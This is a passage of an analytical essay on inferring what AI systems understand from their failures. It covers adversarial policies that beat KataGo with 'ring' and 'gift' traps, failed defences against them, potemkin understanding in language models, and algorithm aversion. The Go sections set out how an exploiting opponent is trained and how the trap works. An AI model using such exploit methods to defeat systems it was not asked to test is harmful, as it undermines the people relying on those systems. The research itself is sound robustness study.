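### When the explanation is earned

Grzankowski and colleagues allow that a failure should make us less confident that a model has a capacity, but only if no equally good explanation of the failure is consistent with the model having it. Somebody can think of such an explanation for almost any failure, so, as with the cardiologist's excuses, we need evidence for it other than the failure itself. The best evidence comes from changing the suspected factor while keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the failure disappears.

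The glow-stick example comes close to this ideal, because the researchers changed only the amount of computation. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol supports the weaker conclusion that the harness accounted for only part of the low score, since the model still fell short of the average human tester without that obstacle.

The change also has to keep the original task. Lawsen's request for a program removed the limit on output, but it removed the long series of moves too, which is where the models had gone wrong. A better test of the output explanation would ask for the same moves in batches, for example twenty at a time, and give the model the position it had reached before each batch. If the errors continued, the length of the answer would not be the cause.

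A change can also teach the system something it lacked before. Many image programs label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which only the shape revealed the right answer, and these networks then labelled such cats correctly. Firestone takes this to show that the networks could have classified by shape all along and had never needed to. But the new training altered the networks, so the result shows that networks of this kind can learn to classify by shape. It doesn't show that the original networks already could, or that the first test was unfair to them.

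Results are harder to interpret when the prompt includes examples, because the examples could in principle teach the skill being tested. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Millière and Rathkopf report Andrew Lampinen's reply that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. A few sentences are very little to learn grammar from, so the examples probably just made the task clear.

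People sometimes disagree about whether a task's demand is separate from the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues gave models puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", and the models did as well as the average person. The models did worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell scrambled the order of the alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can do it easily by looking back at the alphabet. Giving a model a tool that only counts would show whether its scores recover. Even if they did, a critic might say that finding the next letter in a strange alphabet is part of seeing the analogy, and no experiment would settle that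 disagreement.

If the failure persists after researchers change the test, blaming the test becomes much less plausible, as happened with Nim and with the networks that could not tell same from different. But a test can rule out only the factors somebody has thought of. Millière and Rathkopf therefore say the most direct method is to look inside the model. Researchers used this method to find a general method of addition in a network that was still getting new sums wrong. It requires access to the numbers that make up the model, and van Duijn and colleagues note that most such research so far concerns small models and narrow tasks. People outside OpenAI who want to know why GPT-6 Astra failed at something generally have to change the test and try again.

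## Machine failures that seem to belong to the system's understanding

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, loses to a weak opponent that gets it to build a particular shape. Researchers have changed the program and its conditions many times, but the failure recurs. The test is hard to blame, because the opponent makes only legal moves and KataGo has everything it normally uses. The failure seems to come from how KataGo evaluates positions, but how much the error shows about the program's grasp of Go is still an open question.

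In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and a player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it. A group is *alive* if the opponent cannot capture it even with perfect play, and much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive.

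KataGo learned Go mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, which guides the program's search through possible continuations before each move. When it searches a few hundred positions per move, it is stronger than the best human players.

### The ring

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too soon. A game ends when both players pass. The attacker left some stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled, and when KataGo passed, the attacker passed too. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and give KataGo the win, but under the rules of these games the stones meant that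 KataGo lost the whole area. KataGo had trained under the same rules, so this was a real error, but one about when to stop playing. Once the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost every game.

They then trained another attacker against the repaired version, and this one exploited a weakness in a more central part of the game. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains that the attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the attacker captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

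The attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. *Human games* describes how Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the attacker convincingly.

A person can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, is one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong version of KataGo on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

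KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so Pelrine was exploiting the same gap in all 14 losses. A human professional who had lost twice to this trick would presumably have watched for it in the third game. The losses therefore show how reliably an opponent can exploit this gap, but very little about how many other gaps there are.

The trick that beats KataGo would not beat a human champion, since even amateurs easily learn to defend against it, and *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports similar blind spots in other leading Go programs. The comparison may still seem unfair, because nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a champion to look for weaknesses, and such a search might find a different trick that beats any human.

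### Repairs that did not last

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others would also work against new attackers. For the second defence, they alternately trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

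| Program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the defences | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after practice with rings | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after more practice | New ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
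| The same | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent when the network searched 65,536 positions a move. The 81 per cent win rate against the nine-round version, which news reports repeated, also applies only when KataGo searches very little. But no defence stopped every new attacker, and training an attacker usually took much less computing than training the program it beat.

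The "gift" attack is a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids, so it had the relevant information but didn't use it properly.

More search corrects some of the ring errors. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each from the last moment at which it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten when it searched 1,600 positions, but found a winning move in eight when it searched 500,000. This resembles a reader who gets lost in a long sentence and works it out on paper. However, attackers that had trained against deeper search set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from those games, KataGo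 still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions, so too little search does not explain the failure.

### A local gap or a missing concept

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the attack. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours at each stage. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works if the stones form a line or a branching shape, but in a ring the total can return to its starting point and include the same liberties again. If a ring has four liberties and the total goes round three times, it reaches twelve, and a group that is about to die looks safe.

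Wu's best evidence is that KataGo's misjudgement generally disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring but left the inner group surrounded. He said he was more than 70 per cent confident that something like his explanation was correct. Tseng and colleagues later weakened the part about convolution by showing that their vision transformer, which does not depend on passing information between neighbours, was also vulnerable. The rest of his explanation could still be right. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so a program that learns from its own games gains little by judging them correctly.

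On this account, KataGo learned a concept close to, but not the same as, that of a liberty. The correct count of liberties and the faulty one agree in almost every ordinary game, just as addition and Kripke's *quus* agree on small numbers. Unlike the girl in Kripke's example, KataGo has faced cases where the two differ, and its moves fit the faulty count. The rules of Go determine whether a group can survive, so these moves are mistakes whichever concept we say KataGo has.

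There is a good case for calling this failure a local gap. KataGo correctly judges small rings and a huge variety of other groups, and it could hardly beat professionals if it were generally bad at telling which groups are alive. Few of its other judgements depend on large rings, so the gap is peripheral by the earlier measure of what is central to someone's grasp of a subject, although it can lose KataGo the game.

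But a peripheral error should be easy to correct. The cardiologist who was wrong about stable patients could apply a correction to all of them at once. Practising against rings protected KataGo from the ones it had trained on, but new attackers beat it with rings of other sizes or with different stones inside. People find these variations slight and about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the program fails to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn.

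Part of the difference may come from how they are taught. A novice who is told once that a ring dies like any other group when it runs out of liberties can apply this to every ring. KataGo can learn only from examples, which at first made up less than a thousandth of its practice games. But a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the difference, because 18 per cent of the practice games in the nine-round defence were against an attacker.

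Wang and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity. They compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that only one contained a complete ring, and found that a few parts of a late layer responded very differently. So something in the network responds to the ring, or at least to an effect of it. That doesn't show that the network uses a general concept of a ring, since a faulty count would also change when the ring is broken.

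KataGo is best described as having an approximate concept of a living group, one that is good enough for nearly all of Go but wrong in a way that a few corrections do not fix. That makes the error a failure of understanding, so far as "understanding" applies to a program that cannot explain its moves. The error doesn't show that the rest of KataGo's skill is an illusion, just as Copernicus's use of circles doesn't show that he understood nothing about the planets.

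### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Researchers have to infer KataGo's concept of a liberty from its moves. A language model can also define a concept in words, so researchers can compare its definition with how it uses the concept. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 correctly described how to compare decimal numbers, and even used 9.9 and 9.11 to show that 9.9 is larger, but answered 9.11 when asked directly which was larger.

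Zhang attributes such errors to a permanent design limit that makes a model learn to explain a procedure and to carry it out as separate patterns. This example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the same model got the same comparison right when giving a lesson. GPT-4o made the same error and mentioned software versions, in which 9.11 does come after 9.9, so another use of such numbers may have interfered. Zhang grants that models do better when they write out intermediate steps but regards this as a way around the limit. However, needing to write out the steps doesn't usually count as being unable to do the task, as when a person needs pencil and paper to add.

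In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) more systematically studied the gap between defining a concept and using it. They began by asking why a short exam can test a person's understanding. People could in theory misunderstand what a haiku is in countless ways, but in practice they do so in a few regular ones. Someone who thinks the three lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will reveal the mistake when asked for a definition.

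They put this formally. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to every definition or example it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that no human interpretation other than *f*\* answers correctly throughout. The definition is then:

A model has *potemkin understanding* of a concept if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every question *x* in a keystone, but *f* ≠ *f*\*.

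The name refers to the Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

In their main experiment, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the Shakespearean sonnet, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example.

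| Task | Potemkin rate for all models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit a text | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

For generating and editing, the rate is the share of wrong answers, so the models failed about four times in ten. For classifying, random guessing would be right half the time, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to make a rate of 1 equal to chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27 or 28 per cent of the answers were wrong. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

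A model with a consistent but wrong idea of a concept, like the boy who always wrote down the digit he should have carried, should still classify its own examples consistently. To test this, the researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. They doubled the share of disagreements to get an *incoherence* score, where 0 means complete consistency and 1 means no better than chance. The average was 0.22, or a disagreement about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03.

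Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherent concepts as well as wrong ones. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which scored only 0.04 for incoherence but still got about half of the editing tasks wrong. From the score alone, we can't tell whether DeepSeek-R1 may have represented some concepts wrongly but consistently, or whether the examples it generated may have been easy to classify.

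The researchers also had models mark their own work on a wider range of subjects. When a model answered an exam question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and later grade the answers. It also had to grade answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grades differed from what they should have been about 31 per cent of the time, which doubles to a potemkin rate of 0.62. For example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Some of the mismatches, though, may have occurred because a model tried to write a slightly wrong answer, accidentally wrote a right one and then graded it correctly.

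All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and only a new test could show whether the rates hold for the models of 2026. The newer reasoning models in the study did not do better on everything. On the self-marking test, o3-mini did worse than the older GPT-4o, with a rate of 0.66 against 0.46, although it was far more consistent about its own examples.

### What an exam built for people can show

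The argument of Mancoridis and colleagues depends on the premise that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a machine's understanding only if the machine misunderstands things in the ways people do. Otherwise the machine may pass with a misunderstanding that the exam was not designed to detect.

This reasoning is sound, as the earlier formula for slips and guesses shows. When someone without understanding had a 20 per cent chance of guessing correctly, one right answer multiplied the odds of understanding by 4.75. If a system could answer correctly without understanding 80 per cent of the time, a right answer would multiply them by only about 1.2, so it would be much weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a student. A model that gets 95 per cent on one set of exam questions should still get about 95 per cent on another set of the same kind, but we usually want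 to know how it will do on other tasks.

The premise is harder to apply than it looks, because people also misapply rules they could probably state correctly, as most of the doctoral students did in the Linda experiment. So a definition is not a perfect keystone even for people. Because one definition may be too little, Mancoridis and colleagues also tried keystones with several classification questions. The models that passed these did only slightly better afterwards. However, the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions. If it had to get all ten right, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time would qualify only about 60 per cent of the time.

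They also defend the fairness of the tasks with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. Results from a group of people taking the same test would have been better evidence, especially for the questions about psychological bias. Those questions used posts from an online forum, and behavioural scientists may reasonably disagree about whether a post shows the sunk cost fallacy.

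The definition itself has a more serious problem. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation differs from the correct one on even one example in a million. This is close to the strict view that Thrasymachus defended, and it leaves no room for slips. If we applied it to people and counted their slips, a doctor who misread one tracing would not have the correct interpretation of a ventricular rhythm. No short exam could then test a doctor's understanding either, because she could pass it and slip on the next patient. The definition works for people only if we exclude their slips, and doing the same for models would exclude some of the failures in the experiments. It would not exclude them all, because a model that fails four times in ten is making more than occasional slips.

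A model whose misunderstandings are unlike ours may still understand a good deal, and assuming otherwise would be anthropocentric bias. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes one such difference. When people rate how natural a sentence sounds after reading other text, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale. Seeing a picture first hardly changes people's ratings, but it does change a language model's. Lappin suggests that people filter the picture out, whereas the model keeps it in its context. The model's ratings still agree closely with people's overall, so the unusual pattern is not evidence that it judges sentences badly.

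A better reason for doubt is a sharp drop in performance on new kinds of cases. Lappin reports that models deciding whether one sentence follows from another do well on examples like those in their training but quickly get worse on others. Understanding should help with new cases, so such a drop counts against a model even if people fail in the same way.

### Losing confidence in a machine

People often lose more confidence in a machine than in a person after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this *algorithm aversion*. In five studies, participants watched forecasts being made by a statistical algorithm, a human, both, or neither. One task was to predict business students' performance from their applications. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform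 were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. People also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after seeing both make the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people who had not watched an algorithm make mistakes followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Algorithm aversion is therefore not a general dislike of machines. In a review of the research, Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020) list false expectations of algorithms among the causes of aversion, along with people's lack of control over the decision. In a later study by Dietvorst and his colleagues, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment they were allowed made little difference.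 A tiny adjustment cannot correct a large error, so they probably wanted some say in the result more than protection from bad forecasts.

The participants who saw the algorithm forecast more accurately than the human and still chose the human made a mistake. The future forecasts were of the same kind as the ones they had watched, and when that is so, the forecaster with the better average is the better choice. A hospital would make the same mistake, and harm its patients, if it rejected a program for one bizarre misreading and went back to doctors who made more errors on the same tracings.

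But people can also have a good reason for distrust that looks similar from outside, because a machine's average performance does not show where its errors are. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* quotes Wu describing strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". If rings occur in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand, losing all of those games would lower KataGo's average win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But an opponent who knows about the rings can make one in almost every game.

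Rankings based on averages can also mislead. A novice can beat the ring attacker, but the attacker won 3.5 per cent of its games against ELF OpenGo, another program stronger than any human, without having trained against it. The researchers point out that anyone who beat the world's best human player that often would rank among the top 250 in the world.

Suppose a program reads 1,000 heart tracings, of which 40 are of an unusual type. It reads half of the unusual ones and all of the others correctly, for a total of 980. A doctor reads 95 per cent of both types correctly, for a total of 950. If the hospital knows only these totals, it should use the program. If it also knows where the program fails and can recognise the unusual type, it can send those 40 tracings to the doctor, who should get 38 right. The total then rises to 998. At another hospital, where 400 tracings in 1,000 are unusual,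 the program alone would get only 800 right, while the doctor would still get 950.

We can often guess a human expert's weak points from our experience of other people. For example, a cardiologist who can read a difficult tracing can almost certainly read an easy one. Mancoridis and colleagues give a reason to be careful about making such guesses for a machine, and a strange error is a warning that those guesses may be wrong. Such an error justifies looking for other failures of the same kind and checking the machine's work in the meantime, but it doesn't by itself justify preferring a person who makes more errors.

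Go players use KataGo to analyse their games, and they can now ignore its evaluation when a large ring appears on the board. Before 2022 they had no reason to, because its results against ordinary opponents didn't reveal the problem. Researchers found the gift attack only when they trained another opponent to look for a weakness.
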